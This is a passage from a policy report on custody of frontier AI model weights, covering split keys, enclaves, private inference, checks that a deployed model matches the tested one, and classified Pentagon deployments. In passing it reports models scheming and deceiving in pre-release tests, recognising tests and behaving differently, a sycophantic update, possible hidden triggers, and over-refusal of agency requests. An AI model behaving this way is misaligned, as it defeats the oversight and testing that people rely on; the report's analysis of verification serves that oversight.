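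On their own, Holder 1 knows only that the line passes through 12 at x = 1. For each possible secret from 0 to 16, exactly one slope gives a line through that point. The slope was chosen at random, so all 17 secrets remain equally likely, however much computing power Holder 1 has. A real system uses a far larger prime than 17, and one that requires three holders to recover the secret uses a parabola instead of a line.

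### What each rule does to the risk

Suppose each of three holders has an independent 5% chance per year of losing what it holds to a thief, who already has the encrypted file. The chance that the thief collects at least *m* of *n* shares is

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = m to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* holders from *n*. The same formula gives the chance that enough holders are available to unlock the weights, if *p* is now the 95% chance that each one can be reached.

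| Rule | Thief gets the weights, independent risks | Thief gets the weights, with a 1% shared flaw | Holders can unlock the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three full copies | 14.3% | 12.5% | 99.99% |
| Any 2 of 3 shares | 0.7% | 1.5% | 99.3% |
| All 3 shares | 0.01% | 1.0% | 85.7% |

If the risks are independent, requiring all three shares looks almost perfectly secure, but the holders would fail to unlock the weights about one time in seven. Requiring any two of the three is somewhat less secure, but the holders could almost always unlock the weights.

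The third column adds a 1% yearly chance of a flaw that exposes all three holders at once, such as a bug in a key-storage device they all bought. Each holder's total risk stays at 5%. Exposure rises most under the 3-of-3 rule, by about eightyfold, which removes most of that rule's advantage over 2-of-3. If the risks were completely correlated, exposure would be 5% under every rule, and splitting the key would have no benefit.

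Legal compulsion, like a shared flaw, can expose several shares at once. If there is a 2% yearly chance that one government orders two of the three holders to surrender their shares, the yearly chance of exposure under the 2-of-3 rule rises from 0.7% to 2.7%. Under the 3-of-3 rule it rises only to about 0.1%, provided that the third holder is beyond the order's reach. That condition fails if the holders are a developer in California, its cloud company and a federal agency, because American law reaches all three. An order can also forbid a holder to use its share, and under the 3-of-3 rule one such order locks the weights.

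A thief can also combine shares stolen in different years, so over three years the 2-of-3 rule has a 5.5% chance of failing. Holders can reduce this to about 2.2% by replacing their shares every year with points on a new line through the same secret. In the example, the line 7 + 9x gives new shares of 16, 8 and 0. A thief who combines holder 1's old share, 12, with holder 3's new share, 0, gets 1 instead of the secret, 7. Replacing the shares works only if the holders destroy the old ones.

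A two-level rule can make the key both easier to recover and harder to steal than 3-of-3 does. The developer splits the key into two pieces, both needed to unlock the weights, and gives one to the government. Each side then splits its piece among three of its offices, any two of which can recover it. Under the same 5% assumptions, the two sides can unlock the weights 98.6% of the time, and a thief has about a 0.005% chance of doing so. Those figures are optimistic, because offices of one organisation share suppliers, staff and a chain of command.

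### Three powers a government key could carry

A key that can decrypt the weights is the most dangerous kind to give away. A government with the complete key, or with two of three shares, has custody once it can get the encrypted file. A government with one of three shares can't decrypt the weights alone, but it gains custody if the holders combine their shares on one of its machines.

A government can have a veto without being a custodian, because it only needs to be able to withhold its share. Under an *m*-of-*n* rule, *n* − *m* + 1 holders must withhold their shares to block an unlocking. Any one holder can therefore block it under 3-of-3, but under 2-of-3 the other two can go ahead. A government that wants a veto has to insist on a rule that always requires its share, such as the two-level rule.

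Such a veto would not reliably stop a developer from running its model. A server that has already loaded the weights can keep running them after the government withdraws its share. Preventing this would require servers to renew their permission every few hours, and a failure at the government's key office would then cut off the developer's customers. The developer also had the weights before they were encrypted. A government can check that a particular file won't open without its share, but it can't check that the developer has no other copy. The US order to Anthropic in June 2026 was a stronger control because it bound the company regardless of how many copies it had.

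The narrowest power is to authorise one specified job on an attested machine, meaning one whose hardware has signed a report of the software it is running. The government and the developer would both sign a description of the job, including the model version, the test program, a cap on output and an expiry time. A key service would release the key only to an enclave that matched the description. The government would get the agreed results without ever holding the key.

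Authorising each job separately suits copies of a model that are dangerous and rarely needed, such as a helpful-only version kept for testers, because a test can wait a day for a missing signature and a model that serves the public can't.

### Dual-key missiles and key escrow

Britain and the United States shared control of 60 American Thor missiles, which the Royal Air Force operated in eastern England until 1963. Launching a missile required a British officer's key and arming its warhead required an American officer's key, so either country could prevent its use.

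American control was looser at some other NATO bases. In 1960 a visiting group from Congress found allied planes on alert, loaded with American nuclear bombs. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos scientist in the group, recalled that a single American soldier with a rifle was guarding some of the planes. The United States later fitted coded locks to the weapons. Formal American custody had meant little when allied forces were in the cockpits, and a rule that splits the keys to AI weights has the same weakness if one party runs the server.

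Split keys give a government less control over model weights than over missiles, because a developer can make another copy of its weights that needs no government key. Nobody could duplicate a warhead, so withholding a key fully blocked its use. Launching a missile is also a single decision, while a deployed model answers requests continuously.

In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let investigators with legal authority decrypt them. Two agencies, NIST and a part of the Treasury Department, would each hold half of every chip's key. Both belonged to the executive branch, so the split offered little protection against the government itself. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could block investigators' access and still use the encryption. The chip sold poorly and the government dropped it. In 1997 a group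 of leading cryptographers warned that large-scale key escrow would be expensive and would give attackers new targets.

The worry about scale hardly applies to AI weights, which are a few files at a few companies, not millions of telephones. Investigators were also meant to use escrowed keys without the caller knowing, whereas a government's share of a model key could be useless without the developer's cooperation. The warning about new targets still applies to any office whose key can help open the weights.

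### The machine that runs the model

An ordinary processor needs the weights in readable form to run a model. Once the keyholders have unlocked the weights, whoever controls the server may be able to copy them from memory, however the key was split. If a developer, a ministry and a court each held one of three necessary shares and a cloud company ran the model, the cloud company's administrators could have custody of the weights without holding a share.

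More elaborate cryptography can have each holder perform part of the decryption, so that the full key never exists in one place. The decrypted model still ends up on someone's server, where it could be copied. Secure enclaves make copying harder, but physical attacks on them are easiest for the party that has the machine in its own building.

Splitting the key is most useful for weights that nobody is running, such as backups, old checkpoints and files in transit, and much less useful for a model that runs around the clock.

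### Dividing the model itself

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes "shared model governance", in which several parties can train or run a model only if all of them agree. One way to do this is to give each party different parts of the model, so that no machine ever holds all the weights.

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) presents a version for large groups of strangers who train and run a model together. Each participant holds a block of consecutive layers and passes its results to the next. A thief could leave and rejoin under new names until it had collected every block, so neighbouring participants regularly change the weights where their blocks meet. If one block ends with a table of weights **V** and the next begins with **U**, the participants pick a random invertible table **T** and replace the two with **VT** and **T**⁻¹**U**.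 These changes cancel when the current blocks run together, but blocks copied at different times no longer work together, much like old and new shares of a key.

Doing this every 30 seconds slowed the model by 3%. In their tests, repairing a mismatched set of blocks took at least 60% as much training text as starting again. But they tested only models with about half a billion and one billion parameters, and they assume that no attacker holds all the blocks at once. If the only participants were a developer, a cloud company and a government, an intruder who broke into all three at the same time would have the whole model.

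*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests splitting the model unevenly, so that an internationally monitored data centre runs a small but crucial part of it, such as one layer. Every token would have to pass through the monitored site, so the site could stop a model that was already running. The main practical fault in a key-based veto is that it can't do this. However, a developer that held the rest of the model could try to train a replacement for the missing layer, probably for much less than the cost of a new model. The monitored site would also have to handle the model's full traffic.

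### Computing on weights that nobody can read

Cryptographers can also split each weight. Suppose a weight is 7 and two servers hold 10 and 14, which add up to 7 modulo 17. To multiply the weight by 3, each server multiplies its own number by 3 modulo 17, giving 13 and 8. These add up to 4 modulo 17, the same result as 7 × 3, and neither server has learned the weight. Multiplying two secret numbers is harder and requires the servers to exchange messages. The steps between a model's multiplications, such as turning scores into probabilities, need many more exchanges.

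*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 62 systems that run language models under cryptographic protection and projected the resources some of them would need to run larger models.

| System | Who can read the weights | Time per token, 7–13 billion parameters | Projected, 70 billion | Projected, 405 billion |
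|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA (three servers share the weights) | No single server | 164 seconds | 27 minutes | 2.6 hours |
| SIGMA (two parties, with a third preparing key material) | The model's owner | 23–38 seconds, preparation excluded | 115 seconds | 384 seconds |
| BumbleBee (two parties, partly on encrypted data) | The model's owner | 832 seconds | 2.3 hours | 13 hours |

An unprotected 70-billion-parameter model produces a token in tens of milliseconds. PUMA would take more than nine days to produce a 500-token reply from a model of that size. SIGMA looks much faster, but its times exclude preparing and delivering about 1.4 terabytes of key material for such a model. The systems' timings also measure different things. Das and colleagues found that only one pair among 1,891 was directly comparable, so the table gives only orders of magnitude and does not rank the systems.

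PUMA comes closest to what a government would want if it were splitting the keys, but its protection depends on the servers not colluding. Two-party systems typically hide the weights from the customer but not from the owner, so there is still a custodian. Of the 62 systems, 55 assume that every party follows the protocol and only tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives, which is an uncomfortable assumption when the parties are states.

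Progress on running larger models has stalled. The largest model in the review to run under conventional full protection did so in 2024 and had 13 billion parameters. One later system ran a 70-billion-parameter model by encrypting only part of the computation.

Homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on data it can't read, has produced faster results, but in systems that encrypt only the user's text and leave the weights readable to the server. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, ran a 128-token encrypted prompt through Meta's 8-billion-parameter model in 366 seconds on one H100 processor. You, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TurboFHE*, report 25.3 seconds for a prompt of that length on eight H100s, with a different implementation. Both times cover only reading the prompt, and writing a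 reply would take longer. Testing without custody of the weights requires protecting the weights, and encrypting them as well as the text would slow the computation, because many multiplications that now involve one encrypted number would involve two.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* points out that if the weights were encrypted under a joint key, every key holder would have to help decrypt each answer before anyone could read it. Each holder could therefore veto any use of the model, and no one would have custody of the weights. At present prices, this might be practical for a few one-word answers from a small model, but a single attempt at a long cyber test can run to tens of millions of tokens. Enclaves, which slow a model only slightly, are the realistic alternative for now.

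### What developers and governments do today

Some developers already require two people to approve access to weights. Anthropic argued for the practice in *Frontier Model Security* (2023), comparing it to a vault that opens with two keys. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires automatically.

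That physical key proves the employee's identity but holds no part of a decryption key. Software enforces the two-person rule, so someone who took over that software could presumably bypass both people. An order to the company would also apply to everyone involved. Anthropic intended these protections to stop criminals and ordinary insiders, and explicitly excluded sophisticated insiders and states that target the company specifically.

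Banks and other businesses often keep their most important keys in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that use a key without releasing it and can require several operators to be present. Anthropic's account mentions hardware keys only for logging in. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends security keys, a dedicated team to monitor who has access, and encrypted processing. Neither document shows that any frontier developer keeps the decryption keys to its weights in such a module.

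No government has disclosed holding a share of the key to a frontier model's weights, and there is no public report of a trial. The closest examples are the enclave tests. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic could each approve or refuse every computation in their 2024 trial. Singapore's tester had a similar power in the 2026 test of Google's model. A refusal would have stopped only the test, since both companies could run their models elsewhere.

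*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a scheme called model locking, in which new kinds of chip would encrypt the weights during training and a regulator or treaty body would issue the key needed to deploy the model. Several parties might have to authorise the release together. Because the developer would never receive readable weights, the scheme would deal with the hidden-copy problem that weakens an ordinary veto. The developer could still misuse the model on the locked chips.

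*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) similarly describes chips whose rules could be set by anyone from their owner to a quorum of states, but says that several technical problems remain, including physical attack. A thief who extracted a chip's private key could decrypt any weights locked to that chip.

These proposals also have to specify what happens when the key holders disagree. If releasing a model requires every state's key, one hostile or deadlocked government can block the release for everyone. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) would require a multilateral quorum to activate restrictions built into chips, mainly to prevent a government from using them for censorship or repression. Under that rule, a government that wanted to stop a dangerous model would first have to persuade enough other states, and the model would keep running until they agreed.

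## Checking that the model tested is the model deployed

Even a careful government test can mislead, because the public may get a different system from the one tested. Between the test and the release, the developer may train the model further or change its classifiers, its tools or its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. After release, the developer may send some users to another model. A developer can offer evidence, without handing over the weights, that the tested and released versions match. But even if they match, the model can behave differently once the test is over.

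### How the versions come to differ

In 2025 Apollo tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to release it, because it deceived and schemed too readily. Anthropic reported this advice in its system card and said it believed later training had largely fixed the problem. The released version was therefore apparently safer than the one Apollo tested. By contrast, UK AISI's first test of Claude Mythos Preview probably used a weaker checkpoint than the one Anthropic released.

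A developer can also submit a version for testing that performs better than the one it releases. In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, on LMArena, a site that ranks chatbots by users' votes. It came second, but the downloadable version did much worse when LMArena tested it.

Governments often test a version that deliberately differs from the released model. For example, the file of a helpful-only model lent to testers will never match the released model's file. To link the two, someone would have to inspect the training records and confirm that both came from the same parent model.

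Some differences between the model tested and the model deployed are accidental, while others save the provider money. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) recounts that a bug in Anthropic's service kept the most likely tokens from being chosen and went undetected for weeks, so that some English prompts got Thai or Chinese characters in reply. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists smaller models, less precise weights, shorter reasoning and cached answers among the substitutions that a customer can't see.

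Several checks could detect such differences. They are listed here roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Check | What a match shows | What the developer gives away | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | Two files are identical | Almost nothing | Minutes per version |
| Re-running logged requests | The sampled answers fit the stated model and settings | Users' requests, and the weights if an outsider does the re-running | Less than the original cost of each sampled request |
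| Attested serving | A genuine chip loaded the stated software and weights | Little | Under 5% in published estimates |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A particular answer follows from the committed weights | The architecture, in the leading prototype | About 70 to 95 times the original |

### A hash lodged at test time

The developer can run the weights file through a public hash function such as SHA-256 and give the government the resulting hash, which is 256 bits long. Hashing a terabyte at a gigabyte a second takes about 17 minutes. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash. The government can't recover the weights from the hash, so it doesn't gain custody of them.

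A system prompt needs more care because it is short. An official could hash likely wordings until one matched the developer's hash. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to the text before hashing it, and disclosing the number only if an inspector needs to check the prompt.

A tester working through an interface can't tell whether the lodged hash belongs to the model that is answering. At release, someone also has to hash the file that the servers load, or the government is taking the developer's word that it is the model that was tested. The inspectors of Huawei's code had a similar problem. An embedded evaluator could compute both hashes on the developer's machines.

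Hashes also cause false alarms. A developer that stores the same weights at lower precision, or divides them differently among its servers, gets a new hash. The developer could submit a hash for each form of the weights it plans to serve. A full record would also need hashes of the classifiers, the system prompt, the tool settings and the rule that routes users between models.

### Comparing answers and re-running requests

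A government with only interface access can save a large set of answers during the test and compare them statistically with answers from the public model. *From Models to Services* (2026) describes a test of this kind that needed an average of only ten samples per prompt. It detected a range of changes with a median power of 77.4%, meaning that it caught a typical change about three times in four. That result came from models whose weights were available for reference. For closed models, the method can only compare an interface's current answers with its past ones. This could be useful to a government tester that collected some of its answers with the normal safeguards on, since otherwise the comparison would mostly detect the safeguards.

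Re-running the same requests gives stronger evidence, but even the correct model can give different answers to the same request. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. If a machine kept three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 would give 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) would give 101. The order depends on the chip and even on the number of simultaneous users. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which one model gave 80 different answers to 1,000 identical requests, even though it always chose its most likely token.

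Karvonen and colleagues avoid much of this problem by having the developer and the checker use the same random seed, the number that determines the random choices in picking tokens. The checker feeds the finished answer through the model all at once, which is faster than generating it, and measures how much higher the model would have scored another token at each position. When the developer ran the correct model, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method distinguished weights compressed to 4 bits from the originals almost perfectly within 300 tokens, while detecting subtler reductions in precision took about 1,000 to 5,000.

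Differences between chips can hide small changes to a model. When the team tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and treated results from two generations of Nvidia processor, the A100 and the H200, as equally acceptable, its standard score couldn't reliably detect a slight increase in randomness. The score could reliably detect that increase when the checker's hardware and software matched the provider's. A government should therefore ask for the re-run on the same kind of machine the developer uses. The experiments covered changes in precision and sampling, so they don't establish how well the method would detect a little extra training.

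Sampling can also catch selective routing. If a developer sends a fraction *f* of requests to another model, and each re-run reliably detects a substitution, then

P(at least one found in *k* samples) = 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ.

Checking 300 random requests would give a 95% chance of catching a developer that diverted 1% of all requests to a different model. If it diverted only 0.1%, the same chance would require checking about 3,000. The checker must choose the requests after the model has answered them, because a developer that could identify them in advance could send only those to the tested model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) considers a provider that does this by recognising known audit prompts.

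The checker also needs the weights, which a government without custody doesn't have. The developer could do the re-running under an embedded evaluator's supervision. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a monitored facility with its own re-execution hardware. Confidential data would never leave the facility, even in encrypted form. Either arrangement would keep both the weights and the users' requests away from the government.

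A developer could speed up checking by recording a compressed sample of the model's internal values with each answer. *TOPLOC* needs 258 bytes for every 32 tokens and reports perfect detection of changed models, prompts and precision. Karvonen and colleagues found that its fixed threshold failed to detect reduced precision, while their own version needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit weights. But *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) points out that a provider could write any text, run it through the correct model afterwards and record matching values, so the records would show that the model had processed the text but not that it had written it.

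### Attested serving

If the developer serves its model from secure enclaves, the hardware can sign a report that includes the hash of the weights it loaded, which ties the lodged hash to a running machine. This method works less well against a dishonest developer, which controls its own servers and could carry out the physical attacks that have been used to forge such reports. Song also notes that the method depends on particular confidential-computing processors and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. A valid report from one machine doesn't show that every user's request went there, so users or their software would have to check each connection.

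### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that an answer came from the committed weights without revealing them. It relies on checking a calculation being much easier, in some cases, than doing it. Suppose someone claims that multiplying two large tables of numbers, **A** and **B**, gives **C**. A checker can pick a random list of numbers *r* and compare **A**(**B***r*) with **C***r*, which avoids multiplying the full tables. In arithmetic modulo a prime near two billion, a wrong **C** has at most about a one in two billion chance of passing. Proof systems extend this idea to every step of a model and use further cryptography to hide the weights from the checker.

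Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype released on 2 November. Anthropic tested it on a version of Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), one H100 processor can prove about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 20 seconds. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. According to Anthropic's report, as quoted in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a different way of checking answers,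 reports that FlashProve needs 58.8 seconds to prove a single request with a 1,024-token prompt. FlashProve reaches 110 tokens a second only by proving requests in batches.

Proving an answer takes 70 to 95 times the computing of an ordinary run, so nobody will prove every answer. But one H100 could process a sample of 300 full-length requests in about 47 minutes if it ran them in batches, so cost alone would not prevent a government from making spot checks now.

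The bigger obstacle is that FlashProve's proofs cover a slightly different model from the one a developer normally serves. To avoid rounding differences, FlashProve uses whole-number arithmetic and always picks the highest-scoring token. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number model's top choice at every position. A looser check accepts some deviations but proves less. FlashProve also handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, far fewer than a long cyber test needs. Anthropic warns that the time it takes to produce a proof might leak information about the weights.

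Other designs avoid these problems but introduce different ones. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves whole replies, including random token choices, in contexts of up to 16,384 tokens. Proving a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents and takes 41 to 50 times as much computing as generating the answer. But the proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights, so a government that collected them would gradually gain custody. Sable's whole-number version of one Qwen model also had a different top token from the original at 13.7% of positions. A developer could remove this mismatch by using the whole-number version for both testing and public deployment.

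Song's design instead proves that randomly chosen pieces of the model's ordinary computation were done correctly, allowing for small rounding errors. At its default settings, a provider could falsify just under half of the computation in every response without being caught. Lowering that limit to 10% requires about 6.6 times as many samples. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes spot checks that take milliseconds, but each proof includes some of the model's weights.

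### After a light retraining

Suppose a developer lodges a hash of the version that UK AISI tested, trains the model on a few hundred more examples to make it less wordy, and releases the result. The released model's hash won't match the lodged one. The two hashes would differ just as much if the developer had changed one weight or replaced the whole model, so the government can tell that something changed but not whether the change matters.

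The amount of retraining is a poor guide to how much a model has changed. In Che and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning on 128 examples or fewer restored dangerous biology knowledge. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o passed the company's checks but made the model so eager to flatter users that OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

Requiring a full retest after every change would be slow and would discourage repairs. OpenAI fixed the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent within one business day, and a three-week wait for approval would have left users exposed in the meantime. Brundage and colleagues, who warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, offer a better starting point. They propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse when those conditions change.

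Under a rule based on this idea, if the hash changed, no one could claim that the test report described the public model until the new version had been checked. The developer would explain the change, and the testers would run a short set of saved tasks on the new version. They would repeat the full test if the results moved noticeably, or if the developer had added tools, weakened its classifiers or trained the model further in a dangerous subject. The developer could release urgent security fixes before they were tested.

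The short test would need about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success rate from 30% to 60%, at the usual 5% significance level. That many attempts would be impractical on a range like The Last Ones, where one attempt can use 100 million tokens, so the saved tasks would have to be much shorter.

### Models that recognise tests

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected laboratory emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only during those tests. The cars ran the same software in the laboratory and on the road, so a hash of it would have matched. Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess pollution by measuring the cars' exhaust on the road.

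An AI model may recognise a test without being programmed to. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that the model's output expressed suspicion of being tested in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. When the company's researchers suppressed the internal patterns linked to this suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. GPT-6 Astra may have attacked more freely because it recognised that the internet in UK AISI's test was simulated. Testers therefore can't correct for test recognition by assuming that every model behaves better when watched. Fine-tuning can recover a hidden ability, but it doesn't show how the model will act when it believes the consequences are real.

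CAISI's agreements cover what NIST calls "post-deployment assessment" as well as tests before release. Testers could give the model realistic work through ordinary customer accounts, which would also test the system prompt, classifiers, tools and routing that the public gets. The model might still recognise some of these tasks as tests. Records of real use avoid this problem because they contain no tests, but the developer holds them and they include customers' private text. The developer could search the records for agreed kinds of misbehaviour and report the totals, and an embedded evaluator could check a random sample of the records on the developer's premises.

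## Running frontier models on classified networks

An agency that wants to use a model on secret data needs it every working day, on a network that outsiders can't reach. A temporary test account on the developer's ordinary servers doesn't provide that. Vendors supply models for government use in four main ways, listed here by how much control the government gets.

| Form of supply | Where the plaintext weights are | Who administers the machine | Who can update or stop the model | Who can see the queries |
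|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company-hosted service | The developer's servers or its usual cloud | The developer or its cloud company | The developer | The developer, unless its terms forbid it |
| Classified commercial cloud | A cloud company's servers on a classified network | The cloud company's cleared staff | The government and the cloud company; the developer only if the contract and network allow it | The government, and possibly cleared staff of either company |
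| Sealed machine on a government site | Inside the machine's enclave while the model runs | The vendor's cleared staff, a contractor or the agency | The agency can stop it; updates come from the vendor | The government |
| Weights delivered to a government computer | The government's computer | The agency or its contractor | The agency can stop it; a newer model needs a new delivery | The government |

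### Services the company hosts

The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, uses AI widely outside its classified networks. More than 1.3 million of its personnel used GenAI.mil, its unclassified AI platform, in the first five months, according to the department's announcement *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies to Deploy Capabilities*.

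The department rates cloud services by "Impact Level". Levels 4 and 5 cover sensitive but unclassified data, and the government authorised Anthropic's Claude for both in June 2025. Level 6 covers secret data, and level 7 is a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems (Breaking Defense, 2026). A developer's ordinary servers can't take level 6 or 7 data.

In a company-hosted service, the developer's safeguards apply to a government agency much as they do to any other customer. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem once it learned of it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

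A developer can quickly repair or withdraw a model it hosts. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 to comply with the Commerce Department's order, uninvolved customers also lost access to them.

### Claude Gov and OpenAI's classified service

Secret data has to stay on networks that are cut off from the public internet, so the model has to run on those networks too. Cloud companies run separate data centres for this purpose, staffed by people with security clearances. The developer supplies a copy of the weights, the cloud company runs it, and officials query it from their own classified machines.

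US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In November of that year, Anthropic announced it would supply Claude to them through Palantir, a defence software company, on servers run by Amazon Web Services. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic also obtained a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

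Anthropic gave up most of its control over the model in this arrangement. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company can't directly see how the Pentagon uses Claude and has no technical way to enforce its usage policy. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitor can't block anything. Anthropic's remaining influence comes from its contracts and the training it gave the model before delivery.

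*Our agreement with the Department of War*, which OpenAI published on 28 February 2026, describes a very different arrangement. The company wrote that the Pentagon would use its models only through a cloud, with safeguards that OpenAI runs and updates, and that OpenAI would not supply models without their safety training. OpenAI engineers with security clearances would help the government, and cleared safety researchers would stay involved. OpenAI expects its classifiers to let it "independently verify" that the Pentagon respects the company's limits, which include bans on mass domestic surveillance and on using the models to direct autonomous weapons.

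If this description is accurate, OpenAI has more technical control over its model on a classified network than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. To verify anything, its cleared staff would presumably have to see some of the queries, or at least alerts about them. On an isolated network, they or someone else would also have to carry in classifier updates and install them. OpenAI doesn't say whether the Pentagon can refuse an update.

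The evidence for these terms comes only from the vendor, OpenAI. The company published some of the contract's wording, all of it on permitted uses, which allows "all lawful purposes" with limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI also mentions a clause on cloud deployment and describes its control over the classifiers, but it quotes no contract language for either.

OpenAI also ruled out installing its models on "edge devices", meaning computers in the field such as those aboard drones. It argued that this would prevent the models from powering fully autonomous weapons, but a weapon with a data link could still take instructions from a model in a distant data centre. The rule clearly helps with custody, since an enemy who captured a drone would not also capture the weights.

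OpenAI's statement doesn't name the cloud company that would hold the copy. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department to deploy its* cited a New York Times report that OpenAI was not yet on the Amazon cloud that the government uses. OpenAI had just agreed to offer its models to business customers through Amazon, so Amazon might soon have gained custody of some of them in any case.

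### The Pentagon agreements of May 2026

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI on its secret and most highly classified networks. It named seven companies and added an eighth the same day. The eight are SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Each will "provide resources" to deploy its products at Impact Levels 6 and 7.

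Of these companies, OpenAI and Google build frontier models, while Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle run clouds that can host other companies' models. Oracle (2026) called the systems covered by its agreement "classified cloud networks". Nvidia makes the processors and also publishes the weights of its Nemotron models. Custody of those weights hardly matters because anyone can download them.

The department did not disclose where the weights would be, who would administer the servers or whether a vendor could switch its model off. A 2 July letter from Senator Warren's office, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), complained that the department had released "no meaningful information" about contractual guardrails. The public therefore can't tell whether a company on the list has the level of control OpenAI says it has, lacks control as Anthropic does, or has some other arrangement.

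One stated aim of the agreements is to avoid dependence on a single vendor. With several models installed, officials who lose one can switch to another, so each vendor has less leverage when it threatens to withdraw. This protection doesn't require the government to hold any weights. But every developer that joins has to put at least one more copy of its model on someone's servers, and probably two, because secret and top-secret networks are separate.

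### What Anthropic could do to a deployed model

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over a contract and became a legal argument about a vendor's power over a model it has already delivered. In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

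Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February 2026. By the company's undisputed account, he told them that his department had other vendors who "would never hold any veto power over" it. He also said that if Anthropic didn't give way, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without restrictions. Both threats concerned the terms of service, and neither was a demand for the weights.

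Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, replied publicly that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He said that Anthropic had never tried to limit the use of its technology "in an ad hoc manner". He had also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The government justified the designation afterward in a four-page memorandum, which relied on the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude once it was running in a national-security system. In court the government retreated from this claim, and Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that Anthropic had no such access. The government also conceded that Claude was inherently no riskier than any other "black box" model.

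The government's remaining argument was that it "cannot trust Anthropic to ensure the integrity of its models". This concerns what a developer does before delivery. Anthropic trains each version, and the recipient can't read the weights to learn what the training did. The Pentagon could test a new version before installing it, but even careful testing can miss a hidden trigger. The same concern applies to every closed model on the Pentagon's networks, as the government's concession implies. Lin found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage Claude.

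Two courts have ruled on the designations under different laws and reached opposite results. On 27 August Lin struck down the designation made under a defence procurement statute. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that this statute covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and that she held this did not describe a company enforcing its contract in good faith.

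On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it to decline certain tasks, and that the statute didn't require a bad motive. It also held that the Pentagon had enough evidence to conclude that the built-in restrictions and the contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because, in her view, the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, a news report carried by Formosa Deportiva.

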